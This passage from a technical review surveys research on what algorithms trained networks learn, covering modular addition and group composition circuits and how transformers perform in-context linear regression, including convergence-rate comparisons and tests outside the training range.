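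A transformer with few frequencies may therefore have stopped partway to the optimum of its training objective. This is a guess for most published networks, because Schiffman followed this growth at only one modulus. He found a related effect across moduli, where networks generalized sooner after memorizing when more frequencies were available. With p = 11, 13 or 17, they did not generalize within 50,000 steps.

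### Other groups

Modular addition is one case of a broader task, composing the elements of a group. A group is a collection of reversible operations that can be done one after another, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five cards. Doing two rearrangements in a row has the same effect as a single rearrangement, which the network has to output. Unlike in addition, the order of the two can change the result.

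A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each operation, so that multiplying the matrices matches performing the operations in turn. A representation is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones. For modular addition, the irreducible representations correspond to the frequencies. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that networks learn these matrices, multiply the ones for the two inputs and give the highest score to the candidate whose matrix matches the product. Stander and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and argued instead that its neurons detect cosets, such as the 24 rearrangements of five cards that move the first card to third place, and that the network combines several of these detections to identify the answer.

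Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both teams had missed. For five cards, the matrices in the main representation move five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space among themselves, exactly as the rearrangements move the cards. Multiplying the matrices and tracking where each card goes therefore describe the same computation.

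They also tested their explanation more strictly than most, by turning it into a program that reads a network's weights and computes a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. The program runs three times faster than trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of their five-card networks, while the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. The unified account is probably still incomplete, because the guarantee fell below 95% for the rest.

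Morwani and colleagues also extended the maximum-margin result to groups that meet certain conditions, including the groups of rearrangements of up to five items. They proved that the maximum-margin network for these groups uses every irreducible representation except the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every element.

Their proof describes the best weights without showing that training reaches them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) partly address this gap in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They analyzed two-layer networks that square their inputs and train on the full table, with the output scale held small at first. For any finite group, they proved that each neuron almost surely ends up with a single irreducible representation, together with its mirror image if it has one. Their proof that the neurons together get every answer right covers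 only wide enough networks and groups whose elements can be combined in either order with the same result. For other groups, they rely on experiments.

The representation a neuron learns depends partly on its random starting weights. Small representations can score higher on the quantity that training increases, but in the experiments more neurons learned large ones, so neurons often don't reach the best option available to them. The likely reason is that random starting weights contain more of the large representations, and training amplifies this initial difference.

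### Longer sequences

With two inputs, a wasteful solution is still affordable. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, asked what happens when a network must combine k inputs. Their two-layer networks have to multiply all k together at once, using neurons that can only raise a sum to a power. For two inputs this is easy, since xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4. For k inputs, the same trick takes 2^k combinations of plus and minus signs. For addition modulo p, their construction needs

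(k + 1) × 2^(k−1) × (p − 1)/2

neurons when p is odd. With p = 59, that is 174 neurons for two numbers and 163,328 for ten. They prove that the exponential growth is unavoidable in general for these networks, and the widths at which trained networks succeeded, over 2,205 runs, followed the same pattern.

Deeper networks can avoid this width requirement because the inputs can be grouped in any way without changing the sum. A recurrent network, which applies the same weights at every step, can add one number at a time with a width that doesn't depend on k. A layered network can add neighboring pairs, then pairs of those results, adding eight numbers in three rounds.

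Marchetti and colleagues constructed these efficient solutions by hand and did not prove that training finds them. Their evidence that it can comes from trained recurrent networks, which learned one representation at a time and mostly kept the representations separate between steps, as the construction does. They call this evidence partial, which seems right, because a step-by-step solution would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't establish how reliably training finds one. They offer no comparable result for deep layered networks.

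### The same algorithm in different sizes

The learning rule can also change the solution when the task, data and architecture stay fixed. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with 256 neurons in each of two hidden layers on addition modulo 31. They measured how evenly the first-layer neurons contribute using an effective neuron count, (Σa)² ÷ Σa², where a is the size of a neuron's outgoing weights. The count ranges from 1, when only one neuron contributes, to 256, when all contribute equally.

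Under Adam, a standard version of gradient descent, the count was about 154, and around 84 neurons were nearly unused. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received a learning signal of the same size, the count rose to 254. Both kinds of network used waves to add, and their training loss, margin and total weight differed by only a few percent. Test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

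| | Adam | Equalized signals |
|---|---|---|
| Effective neurons, of 256 | 154 | 254 |
| Share of neurons removable, smallest first, with accuracy above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Average accuracy as random neurons are deleted (0 to 1) | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Passes through the data to learn subtraction next | 640 | 1,540 |

Learning subtraction from scratch took 1,410 passes, so only the concentrated network benefited from earlier training on addition. Much of its advantage came from its spare neurons, which it could use for the new task.

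Networks trained with three other established learning rules, including one that keeps only the sign of each gradient, fit the training questions, but their accuracy on the other questions stayed near zero for 15,000 passes. In these experiments, the learning rule determined whether a network generalized and how many neurons it used, but every network that generalized used the same family of algorithms.

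### Which measures the solution meets

The learned solution is as exact as any other. It is also close to optimal under the training objective in networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding. For these networks, theory and experiment agree that each neuron uses a single frequency and that the network as a whole uses all of them. The case is weaker for transformers because they usually stop with a few frequencies, and Schiffman's approached the full set only after long training with weight decay. The solution uses far more neurons than necessary, since three would be enough. Training does little to favor the three-neuron version because weight decay penalizes large weights, not the number of neurons.

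## Evidence from matching outputs: linear regression in context

Modular addition networks are small enough for researchers to interpret their weights. Most of the evidence on linear regression comes from transformers with about a dozen layers, which are much harder to interpret, so researchers have mainly compared these networks' predictions with those of known methods.

The task is to work out a linear rule from examples. The rule is y = w·x, where x is a list of d numbers, w is a list of d coefficients, and w·x is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The prompt contains pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, followed by a new x, the query, whose y the network must predict. Every prompt has a new w, so the network can't store the answer in its weights. It must adapt to the examples in the prompt while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning.

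### Three ways to find the coefficients

Let X be the table whose rows are the example inputs, and y the list of their outputs. All three methods use two summaries of the data, S = XᵀX and b = Xᵀy. S gives the curvature of the squared error, or how steeply it rises as the coefficients move away from their best values.

*Least squares* finds the coefficients with the smallest total squared error in one calculation, w = S⁻¹b. The hard part is inverting S.

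*Gradient descent* starts from w = 0 and repeats w ← w − η(Sw − b), where η is the step size. The same procedure trains networks, but here it would run inside the network's layers and adjust only the estimate of w for one prompt.

*Newton–Schulz iteration* builds up an approximate inverse M of S by repeating M ← 2M − MSM, and then uses w = Mb.

The pairs (0.1, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) follow the rule y = 3x. With one coefficient, S is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.1 and b is 0.03 + 0.27 = 0.3, so least squares gives 0.3/0.1 = 3. Gradient descent from 0 with step size 1 gives 0.3, then 0.57, then 0.813. Each step removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the relative error after k steps is 0.9^k. Newton–Schulz iteration starts from M = 1, moves to 1.9, then 3.439, and converges to 1/S = 10. Its relative error is 1 − SM, and each step squares it, because 1 − S(2M − MSM) = (1 − SM)². After k steps the relative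 error is 0.9^(2^k).

| Steps | Error of gradient descent | Error of Newton–Schulz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.034 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.0000014 |

Gradient descent needs 128 steps to get as close as Newton–Schulz does in 7.

With several coefficients, the error curves more sharply in some directions than in others. A step size small enough for the most sharply curved direction makes slow progress in the flattest. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the condition number, κ. Gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows like κ × log(1/ε) to reach an error of ε, while Newton–Schulz needs only about log κ + log log(1/ε). Gradient descent is a first-order method because it uses only the slope of the error. Second-order methods such as Newton–Schulz also correct for curvature.

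### From least squares to gradient descent

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on linear functions with 20 coefficients, drawing the inputs and coefficients from normal distributions. They scaled the squared error so that always answering zero would score 1. The trained network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares reaches zero error at 20 examples, because 20 exact examples determine 20 coefficients. With fewer examples, many functions fit, and least squares gives the one with the smallest coefficients, which is Bayes-optimal for this training distribution. The network's error stayed close to that of least squares with fewer than 20 examples too.

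Memorization can't explain this performance. The network saw 32 million lists of coefficients in training, but using the closest one for each new prompt would give an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues trained the network on only 10,000 lists, it did about as well, although using the closest list would then give an error of about 0.5.

These results concern the function that the network computes and leave its steps open. Attention happens to suit gradient descent. Starting from w = 0, one step gives η times the sum of all the yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a query q is

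η × Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·q).

An attention head computes this sum if it compares q with each xᵢ and copies yᵢ in proportion to the match. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down weights that make a single layer do this. They used linear attention, which omits softmax, the usual formula for turning the matches into shares that add up to 1. Their layer also subtracts its current prediction from each example's y and passes the remaining error to the next layer, so K layers can take K steps of gradient descent.

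They then trained one such layer from random weights on rules with ten coefficients. Its predictions on 10,000 new tasks were almost the same as those of one gradient step with the best step size. They also ran three checks that went beyond matching predictions:

- After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the handwritten ones, and averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged.
- On inputs larger or smaller than those in training, the layer's error rose just as that of gradient descent did.
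- When they applied the layer repeatedly, with a damped step, its loss fell at the same rate as that of repeated gradient descent.

The evidence that a single layer of linear attention implements gradient descent is therefore very strong. It is weaker for deeper networks, which did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs between steps. For a five-layer network, they had to fit a separate step size and transformation strength for each layer, and averaging the trained and handwritten weights no longer preserved the loss.

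Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, compared standard transformers with a wider range of methods, on rules with eight coefficients. They measured the average squared difference between the network's predictions and a known method's, and also compared the coefficients implied by those predictions. On both measures, a 16-layer network was within 0.01 of least squares. Its results on prompts with fewer than eight examples are the most informative, because many rules fit such prompts perfectly and the known methods select different ones.

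The best match also depended on depth. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares itself. This comparison only identifies the closest of the algorithms tested, which may still be a poor fit, as it was for one-layer networks.

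Akyürek and colleagues also used probes, small models trained to recover a chosen quantity from a layer's activity. On problems with four coefficients, a probe could recover b from around layer 7 and the least-squares coefficients from around layer 12. This order would be expected if the network computes b first and then solves for the coefficients. But gradient descent and least squares both use b, so finding it isn't evidence for one over the other.

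### Newton's pace

If each layer took one gradient step, a 12-layer network would improve quite slowly from layer to layer. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023), Fu, Chen and colleagues measured how fast such a network actually improves, using the same design and task as Garg and colleagues.

A transformer makes its prediction only after the last layer, using a linear formula called a readout that turns the final list of numbers into an answer. To get predictions from earlier layers, Fu and colleagues froze the network and trained a new readout for each layer. A readout is the same for every prompt, so it can't solve the regression by itself, and the layers before it must have done most of the computation. But a readout shows only what someone could extract from a layer, which may differ from what the later layers use.

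They compared these predictions with those of known methods in two ways:

- **Similarity of errors.** They gave both methods the same sequence of examples and listed each one's errors after one example, after two, and so on. They then computed the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated.
- **Similarity of induced weights.** A transformer never states its coefficients. To infer them, they kept the examples fixed, asked for predictions on many queries, and found the coefficients that best fit the answers. They then compared these with the other method's coefficients, again by cosine similarity.

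Cosine similarity ignores overall size, so errors of 0.1 and −0.2 perfectly match errors of 1 and −2. Fu and colleagues report reaching the same conclusion for the induced weights with an ordinary distance, which depends on size.

For each layer, Fu and colleagues looked for the number of steps at which a known method was most similar to the network. Between layers 3 and 9, each extra layer matched about three more Newton–Schulz iterations. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. Progress slowed in the last few layers, where the network had nearly reached the least-squares solution. They suggest that training put little pressure on the network to become more precise because the error was already tiny.

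A harder version of the task gave half the directions 100 times the curvature of the other half. The directions changed from prompt to prompt, so the network couldn't learn one fixed correction. It still matched about 21 Newton–Schulz iterations by the end, as it had on the easier task, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps.

The network was probably not running Newton–Schulz iteration as a programmer would write it. Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out k iterations with k + 8 layers. With that construction, 12 layers would allow only four iterations. The network's progress also matched that of BFGS, another method that uses curvature. Fu and colleagues therefore "do not claim that Transformers specifically implement Iterative Newton", only that they implement some approximate second-order method.

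### The reply from gradient descent

Fu and colleagues compared the network with plain gradient descent, but the deeper networks studied by von Oswald and colleagues had already departed from that method. Vladymyrov, von Oswald and colleagues proved in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) that GD++ can reach a second-order rate, with the number of steps growing like log κ + log log(1/ε).

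The speed comes from the transformation of the inputs. Between gradient steps, GD++ shrinks the inputs, and it shrinks them most in the directions with the largest curvature. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 and another 0.1, so κ is 10. If each layer multiplies the inputs in a direction by 1 − s/(3s_max), where s is that direction's curvature and s_max the largest, κ falls as follows:

10 → 4.8 → 2.4 → 1.5 → 1.09 → 1.005.

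Once κ is close to 1, a single step size suits every direction and gradient descent converges almost at once. The last few values also show the typical second-order pattern, in which the distance from 1 falls faster and faster.

GD++ takes gradient steps on the transformed data but also corrects for curvature, so either side can cite it as support, as Fu and colleagues do. Much of the dispute is therefore about what to call the method. Both sides agree that the network does something faster than plain gradient descent and that attention layers can do this by changing the data as they process it.

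### What a matched rate can settle

A network's convergence rate is good evidence against slow methods. For a broad class of problems that includes linear regression, any method that relies on gradients alone needs at least on the order of log(1/ε) steps to reach error ε. A network that reaches that error in far fewer layers can't be taking one gradient step per layer.

Matching outputs are much weaker evidence for any particular fast method. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods in which each step raises the error to the nth power. Newton–Schulz iteration is the case n = 2. Three of its steps raise the error to the eighth power, as one step of the n = 8 method does. A layer that matches three Newton–Schulz iterations therefore matches one iteration of the eighth-order method exactly, on every prompt,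 so comparing predictions from one layer to the next cannot distinguish the two methods.

Transformers may also be able to outperform Newton's method. Giannou and colleagues trained transformers with up to 40 layers on logistic regression, a related task with yes-or-no answers. The shallower ones seemed to do better than Newton's method with as many steps as they had layers.

Models can also reach similar accuracy by different methods. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one item at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. Its average error was close to that of five Newton–Schulz iterations. But when tested on examples it had already read, the LSTM did better on recent ones than on early ones, while the five iterations did equally well on both. The LSTM behaved more like a version of gradient descent that updates on each example as it arrives.

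The final answers are the least informative of all, because gradient descent and Newton–Schulz both end at the least-squares solution.

### Methods that nobody supplied

In most of the studies so far, researchers started with a list of textbook methods and checked which one fit best. In others, the network learned a method that was not on the list, or one that differed from the method it was taught.

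Vladymyrov and colleagues added noise to the outputs and varied the amount from prompt to prompt. The best response to noise is to shrink the estimated coefficients, by a factor of about n/(n + σ²) for n examples and noise variance σ². With 20 examples, that factor is 0.8 when the variance is 5 and 0.95 when it is 1. The network doesn't receive the variance as input. In the learned solution, each layer rescales the outputs by 1 + ωΣyᵢ², and a negative ω shrinks them more when they are large, which tends to happen when there is more noise. The layers also carry over part of the previous update, as momentum methods do. This combination did better than GD++, which behaved as if every prompt had the same amount of noise.

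#### One rule in three settings

In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) gave linear-attention transformers a table of numbers with one block missing. In regression terms, block A holds the example inputs, B their outputs, C the query inputs and D the missing answers. They trained separate networks in three settings. In the first, attention could use the whole table. In the second, each attention head could read only the data held on one of several machines. In the third, attention had to work through a bottleneck of 5 dimensions instead of 18.

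To extract the learned algorithm, they replaced similar weights with a common value, deleted the smallest ones and checked that the network still worked. In the first setting, what remained was simple enough to read off as an update rule:

A ← A − ηρA(AᵀA) and B ← B − ηρB(AᵀA)
C ← C − γρA(AᵀC) and D ← D − γρB(AᵀC)

Here η and γ are constants, and ρ is 1 divided by the largest curvature in A. The first line evens out the curvature, as in GD++. The second line moves the answers into D. The outputs in B come from applying a fixed linear rule to the inputs in A, so whenever a step subtracts an amount from C, it subtracts the rule's output for that amount from D. D starts at zero, so once C has shrunk to zero, D holds the answers with their signs reversed.

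The networks in the other two settings used the same rule with small changes. With several machines, each ran the update on its own data, and they averaged only C and D. With the bottleneck, the network first compressed the examples using what looked like a random projection. Over ten seeds, the extracted rule reproduced the networks' activity at every layer with an average squared difference below 0.0006.

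This evidence is stronger than a matched rate because it comes from the weights and covers the intermediate values. But the rule is less new than the paper's title suggests. For a single query with one output, it is the GD++ update, as Lutz and colleagues acknowledge, though they argue that it is closer to Newton–Schulz iteration than to gradient descent. The new finding is that training reached the same rule under three different restrictions. Their proof of second-order convergence uses η = 1/3 and γ = 1, whereas the trained networks had η of about 1 and γ of about 1.9.

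#### A student that differs from its teacher

Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, studied classification, where each label y is +1 or −1 and the network looks for coefficients θ that separate the two groups. Writing zᵢ for yᵢxᵢ, the loss L(θ) is the average of e^(−θ·zᵢ), which is large when θ puts examples on the wrong side. They trained one layer of ordinary softmax attention to copy a single step of gradient descent,

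θ ← θ − α∇L(θ),

and proved that it learns normalized gradient descent instead:

θ ← θ − α′∇L(θ)/L(θ).

Softmax explains the difference. The gradient is, up to a constant factor, the sum of the zᵢ weighted by e^(−θ·zᵢ). Dividing by the loss makes those weights add up to 1, which is what softmax does to any set of scores. The layer can therefore carry out the normalized step exactly, but has no simple way to undo the division.

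The student's step size α′ is about α × e^(σ²/2), where σ is the spread of the inputs. The factor e^(σ²/2) is roughly the value of the loss at the random starting points used in training, so it cancels the student's division by the loss there, and student and teacher take nearly the same step. They diverge when the layer is applied repeatedly, because the teacher's steps become very small as the loss falls and the student's don't.

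Zhang and Cao think this suggests that transformers can discover algorithms as well as imitate them. Their proof shows that the learned algorithm can differ from the teacher's, but the architecture already included the normalization before training began.

#### Heavy-ball acceleration

Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, returned to linear regression, with a network that writes down its intermediate steps. A single layer of linear attention writes an estimate of the coefficients, adds it to the prompt, reads everything again and writes the next estimate. The method it learned, called heavy-ball, adds momentum to gradient descent:

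w_{t+1} = w_t − α_t(Sw_t − b) + β_t(w_t − w_{t−1})

The last term repeats part of the previous move. In the y = 3x example, a step size of 1 with β = 0.5 from the second step on gives 0.3, 0.72 and 1.158, while gradient descent gives 0.3, 0.57 and 0.813.

Cai and Cao trained the network in two stages. It first learned to reproduce the successive estimates of a gradient-descent teacher. They then removed the teacher, so the network worked from its own earlier estimates, and scored every estimate by its distance from the true coefficients. The network could now lower its loss by getting closer to those coefficients in fewer steps. Neither stage included examples of the heavy-ball method.

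In experiments with 16 coefficients and 32 examples, and with 12 coefficients and 24 examples, the trained network closely matched a well-tuned heavy-ball method. Both stages of training were necessary. The first gave the network a stable procedure for the second to improve, but one no faster than gradient descent. When training started with the second stage, it broke down because the gradients became too large to compute. This probably happened because each estimate feeds into the next, so a network with random weights can magnify its own errors.

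The network also needed labels marking the position of each estimate. Without them, it was only as fast as gradient descent. Momentum requires treating the latest estimate differently from the one before it, which is hard without labels to distinguish them.

Cai and Cao also proved a version of the result for very large problems, with some of the starting weights set by hand. They showed that in the second half of the sequence, each estimate comes close to the heavy-ball estimate from one step earlier. In their proof, any estimate this network can produce after t steps is the true w multiplied by some combination of the powers S, S², …, Sᵗ. The heavy-ball method with the best coefficients gives the most accurate such combination at every step, so training for accuracy pushes the network toward the same estimates.

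This argument is about the estimates, not how the network computes them. Heavy-ball uses only the last two estimates, but the attention layer can use all the earlier ones, so the network could reach nearly the same sequence by a different calculation.

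## Evidence from stress tests: regression beyond the training data

A transformer's predictions can nearly match those of least squares on prompts like those in training. The network may be running a procedure that solves any regression problem, or it may compute something that agrees with least squares only over the range of numbers seen in training. Testing the network on numbers outside that range can distinguish these possibilities, because least squares works just as well there.

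Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, distinguish two problems called least squares. In the statistical problem, the examples are noisy or too few to determine the coefficients, and a network does well if its average error is close to that of the Bayes-optimal predictor. In the numerical problem, the examples determine the coefficients, and the task is to calculate them. Numerical analysts expect a method for the numerical problem to have machine precision, meaning an error near the limit of the computer's arithmetic, and generality, meaning that the same procedure works on typical and unusual problems.

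With the 32-bit numbers that Liu and colleagues used, the limit is an error of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ when squared. Garg and colleagues' 12-layer network was typically off by about 2%, even after 40 examples. A 2% error is excellent for noisy data but useless for simulating turbulence, where small errors build up.

### Two tests that standard transformers fail

To test precision, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on noiseless problems with 20 examples and five coefficients. If each layer carries out one or more steps of an iterative method, deeper networks should keep getting more precise. At first they did, and they improved faster than gradient descent, in line with the Newton-like convergence that Fu and colleagues reported. But a 64-layer network did little better than a 32-layer one, and the lowest squared error was about 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent kept improving until it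 reached machine precision, with a squared error almost a million times lower than the best transformer's.

One test of generality used a 12-layer transformer trained on problems that all had the same largest and smallest curvature, so a single step size suited all of them. The test multiplied the targets by ten and left the distribution of inputs unchanged. With gradient descent that starts from zero, this makes every estimate ten times as large and the squared error 100 times as large, but the transformer's squared error grew about 10⁸-fold.

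These results rule out a faithful implementation of gradient descent or Newton's method, but not a rough one, because a network that carried out each step approximately, and only for numbers about as large as those in training, would also fail both tests.

### Why softmax attention cannot multiply exactly

Liu and colleagues broke gradient descent and Newton's method into three operations: copying numbers between positions, taking weighted sums, and multiplying two numbers. Two-layer transformers learned the first two to a squared error of 10⁻⁸. On multiplication, even eight-layer transformers only reached an error of 10⁻⁶, and adding heads or width helped little.

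They also proved that one head of softmax attention can't square every number exactly. Softmax attention outputs a weighted average, which can't exceed the largest value being averaged, and those values grow only in proportion to the inputs, while squares grow faster. Restricting the range of inputs doesn't help, because softmax is so smooth that an exact match on any interval would force a match everywhere.

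Approximate squaring is possible, though. Suppose a head reads from two positions, one holding u and the other 0, and scores the first higher by εu, where ε is small. Its output is

u ÷ (1 + e^(−εu)) ≈ u/2 + εu²/4.

Later weights can subtract u/2 and multiply by 4/ε, which leaves roughly u². With ε = 0.1, this gives:

| u | Correct square | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9992 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.93 |
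| 30 | 900 | 543 |

The approximation is decent for small numbers but very inaccurate for large ones. A smaller ε extends the range over which it works, but also increases the factor 4/ε, which magnifies rounding errors.

More heads and layers can do better than this. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) constructs softmax layers that approximate a function to adjustable precision by storing its values at many points and using attention to select among them. Liu and colleagues argue that such constructions typically need a number of parameters that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The proof therefore rules out only exact multiplication, and it covers only one head in one layer. For deeper networks, the evidence comes from the eight-layer experiment.

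### Coming close to machine precision

Some architectures, including linear attention and gated convolutions, multiply directly. A gated convolution transforms the input in two ways and multiplies the results entry by entry. With hand-written weights, gated convolutions ran gradient descent to a squared error of about 10⁻¹³, and rounding errors didn't build up much even over 100 layers.

When Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of network to solve whole regression problems, its squared error stayed around 10⁻⁵. Training didn't produce the algorithm, even though the architecture could represent it.

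They then gave the network an easier task. It received the examples and a current estimate of the coefficients, and had to output the gradient, which is all that one step of gradient descent needs. Precision still stalled under standard training. Each training update uses a random batch of problems, and once the error is tiny, different batches push the weights in unrelated directions. Liu and colleagues therefore measured how well the updates from different batches agreed. They lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, while agreement was high and raised it when agreement was low. They also averaged successive updates to reduce noise.

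With this recipe, three-layer networks of both kinds learned the gradient to a squared error of 10⁻¹³. When applied repeatedly, they solved whole problems to about 10⁻¹². The recipe could also teach networks to perform four steps at once, to 10⁻¹⁰. Deeper networks needed layer normalization, a standard rescaling step, to train stably, but it made precision more than 1,000 times worse.

This improves precision, but it is weak evidence about whether networks discover algorithms, because the researchers chose the algorithm and supplied the correct output of every step.

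### Division by layer normalization

Least squares also needs division, which attention doesn't provide. Gradient descent avoids division by repeatedly multiplying and adding. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, looked for a network that divides directly.

The task was to fit a line to 50 noisy points with one input each. If x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and outputs, V is the variance of the inputs and C is their covariance with the outputs, the least-squares prediction at a query u is

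ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄).

Layer normalization can compute C/V. It takes the list of numbers at one position, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose C is 6 and V is 2, and a layer writes the list (2, 0.006, −0.006, −2). The entries that carry C are so small that the standard deviation depends almost entirely on V, and here it is almost exactly √2. Normalization turns 0.006 into about 0.00424, and multiplying by the constant 1000/√2 gives 3, which is C/V.

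Hagiwara trained a two-layer linear-attention network ten times, using a penalty that pushes unneeded weights toward zero. If a network divides in this way, the reciprocal of the standard deviation in its second layer should track 1/V from prompt to prompt. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in only two of the ten runs. It was 0.51 in the most accurate run, so that network probably used another method.

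In the follow-up *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, Hagiwara (2026) kept the query out of the averages, where it had caused small errors. The best run's squared error fell from 0.00063 to 0.000058, about what four well-tuned gradient steps achieve. The correlation again exceeded 0.9 in two of ten runs, this time including the most accurate one. Hagiwara also showed that the terms of the least-squares formula explain that network's output almost perfectly. This adds little, because the training target was the least-squares answer, so any accurate network would show the same fit. The correlations are better evidence because they concern a step inside the network.

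Hagiwara suggests that the networks learned to divide because two layers can't fit enough gradient steps. The average errors cover only prompts like those in training, so it's unclear whether a network that divides this way would perform better on other prompts.

### Collapse outside the training range

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, tested range much more thoroughly. They trained 12-layer transformers on noiseless polynomials of degree 1 to 6, with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1, then tested them with coefficients drawn from wider ranges. Least squares stays exact however wide the range.

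These are the squared errors for straight lines. The last row is the expected error of a method that always answers zero.

| Network | Range ±1 | ±2 | ±5 | ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 4.3 | 27 |
| Retrained without final normalization | 0.000004 | 0.025 | 5.1 | 36 |
| Retrained with linear attention | 0.000009 | 0.03 | 3.5 | 30 |
| No attention or normalization | 0.00007 | 0.26 | 7.8 | 42 |
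| Standard, trained on ±5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.6 |
| Built-in ridge regression | 0.0007 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Always zero | 0.44 | 1.8 | 11 | 44 |

Doubling the range made the standard transformer's error thousands of times larger. At ten times the range, the model was not much better than answering zero. The curves for all six degrees looked alike. With a textbook method they should differ, because fitting a sixth-degree polynomial is a much harder numerical problem than fitting a line.

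Networks can also fail on inputs outside the training range that are no larger than the training inputs. Naim and colleagues trained a network on inputs from 0 to 1, and it failed when tested on inputs from −1 to 0.

They identify two bottlenecks. The first is layer normalization at the end of the network, which limits the overall size of the final list of numbers. The readout is a fixed function of that list, so no prompt can produce an answer beyond some fixed bound, and any sloping line eventually passes that bound.

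The second is that attention narrows to a few examples. Naim and colleagues measured this with an effective number of positions, 1 ÷ Σa², where the a's are the attention weights. This equals the actual number of positions when attention is uniform, and 1 when all the attention is on one position. When they drew queries from nine times the training range, the effective number fell to about 1.8 in the first layer. A network that attends to so few positions can hardly fit a line to the examples in the prompt.

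Neither bottleneck explains the collapse in the table. Removing the final normalization and retraining made almost no difference. Flattening the attention weights didn't help either, whether Naim and colleagues did it after training or throughout. The narrowing appeared when they moved the query, whereas the table comes from changing the coefficients. The strongest evidence is that a network with no attention or normalization, which simply averages a summary of each example, collapsed just as badly.

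### Architecture or training?

Researchers who think that transformers run gradient descent can reply that training did not require the models to do better, since the loss measures only errors on training prompts. Once those errors are tiny, further precision barely lowers the loss, as Fu and colleagues suggested. Liu and colleagues' trouble with batch noise supports this reply.

Gradient descent can itself fail on unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier y = 3x example, S was 0.1, and a step size of 1 removed a tenth of the error each time. If the inputs are five times as large, S becomes 2.5, and each step multiplies the error by 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so the estimates get worse. Von Oswald and colleagues had tuned gradient descent's step size to the training range, which is why it did no better than the trained layer on larger inputs. The rule that Lutz and colleagues extracted would also overshoot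 on much larger inputs, because the network's weights fix the rule's scale according to the largest curvature typical of training prompts.

This defense works only for changes to the inputs, because curvature doesn't depend on the targets. Gradient descent with a fixed step size therefore passes the tests in which Liu and colleagues and Naim and colleagues scaled the targets or coefficients, but standard transformers failed them. When von Oswald and colleagues scaled the coefficients, the single layer of linear attention they had trained still performed like gradient descent, though they found weaker agreement in networks with softmax and layer normalization. The case for gradient descent is thus strongest in simplified networks, and the standard transformers in these tests are better described as approximating least squares over the range they trained on.

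Two of the limits come from the architecture, so no amount of training would remove them. A network that reads its answer from a normalized list can't give arbitrarily large answers, and a single softmax head can't multiply exactly. The collapse just outside the training range looks more like a failure of training, because it appeared in networks without either limit and moved when the training range did. Training on ±5 kept the error at or below 0.03 out to ±5, but made the network less accurate on small coefficients. A network trained on ±100 had errors above 2,000 even for small coefficients, probably because the huge targets made it hard to train.

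Liu and colleagues also found that a network can reach near-perfect precision on its training distribution without learning the right rule, even when its architecture can express that rule. They trained gated convolution and linear attention networks, which can both represent a gradient step exactly and learned it to about the same precision. On targets outside the training range, the gated convolution did well, with a generalization gap 10,000 times smaller than the standard transformer's. The linear attention network did almost as badly as the transformer, and its estimates eventually diverged.

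Naim and colleagues did build one network that stayed accurate across the whole range. A transformer converts the inputs into features, and a ridge regression fits them to the targets. The researchers built in the regression themselves, so multiplying the targets by ten multiplies the predictions by ten, whatever the transformer has learned.

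## Evidence from varying the training tasks

Unlike the stress tests, which changed the inputs to a trained network, other experiments change the training tasks, usually by limiting how many there are. If every training prompt uses one of 64 fixed lists of coefficients, a network can lower its training loss by storing those lists, but it will then do badly on a new list. The best predictor for the 64 lists therefore differs from the best predictor for the wider distribution they came from.

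### Two optimal predictors

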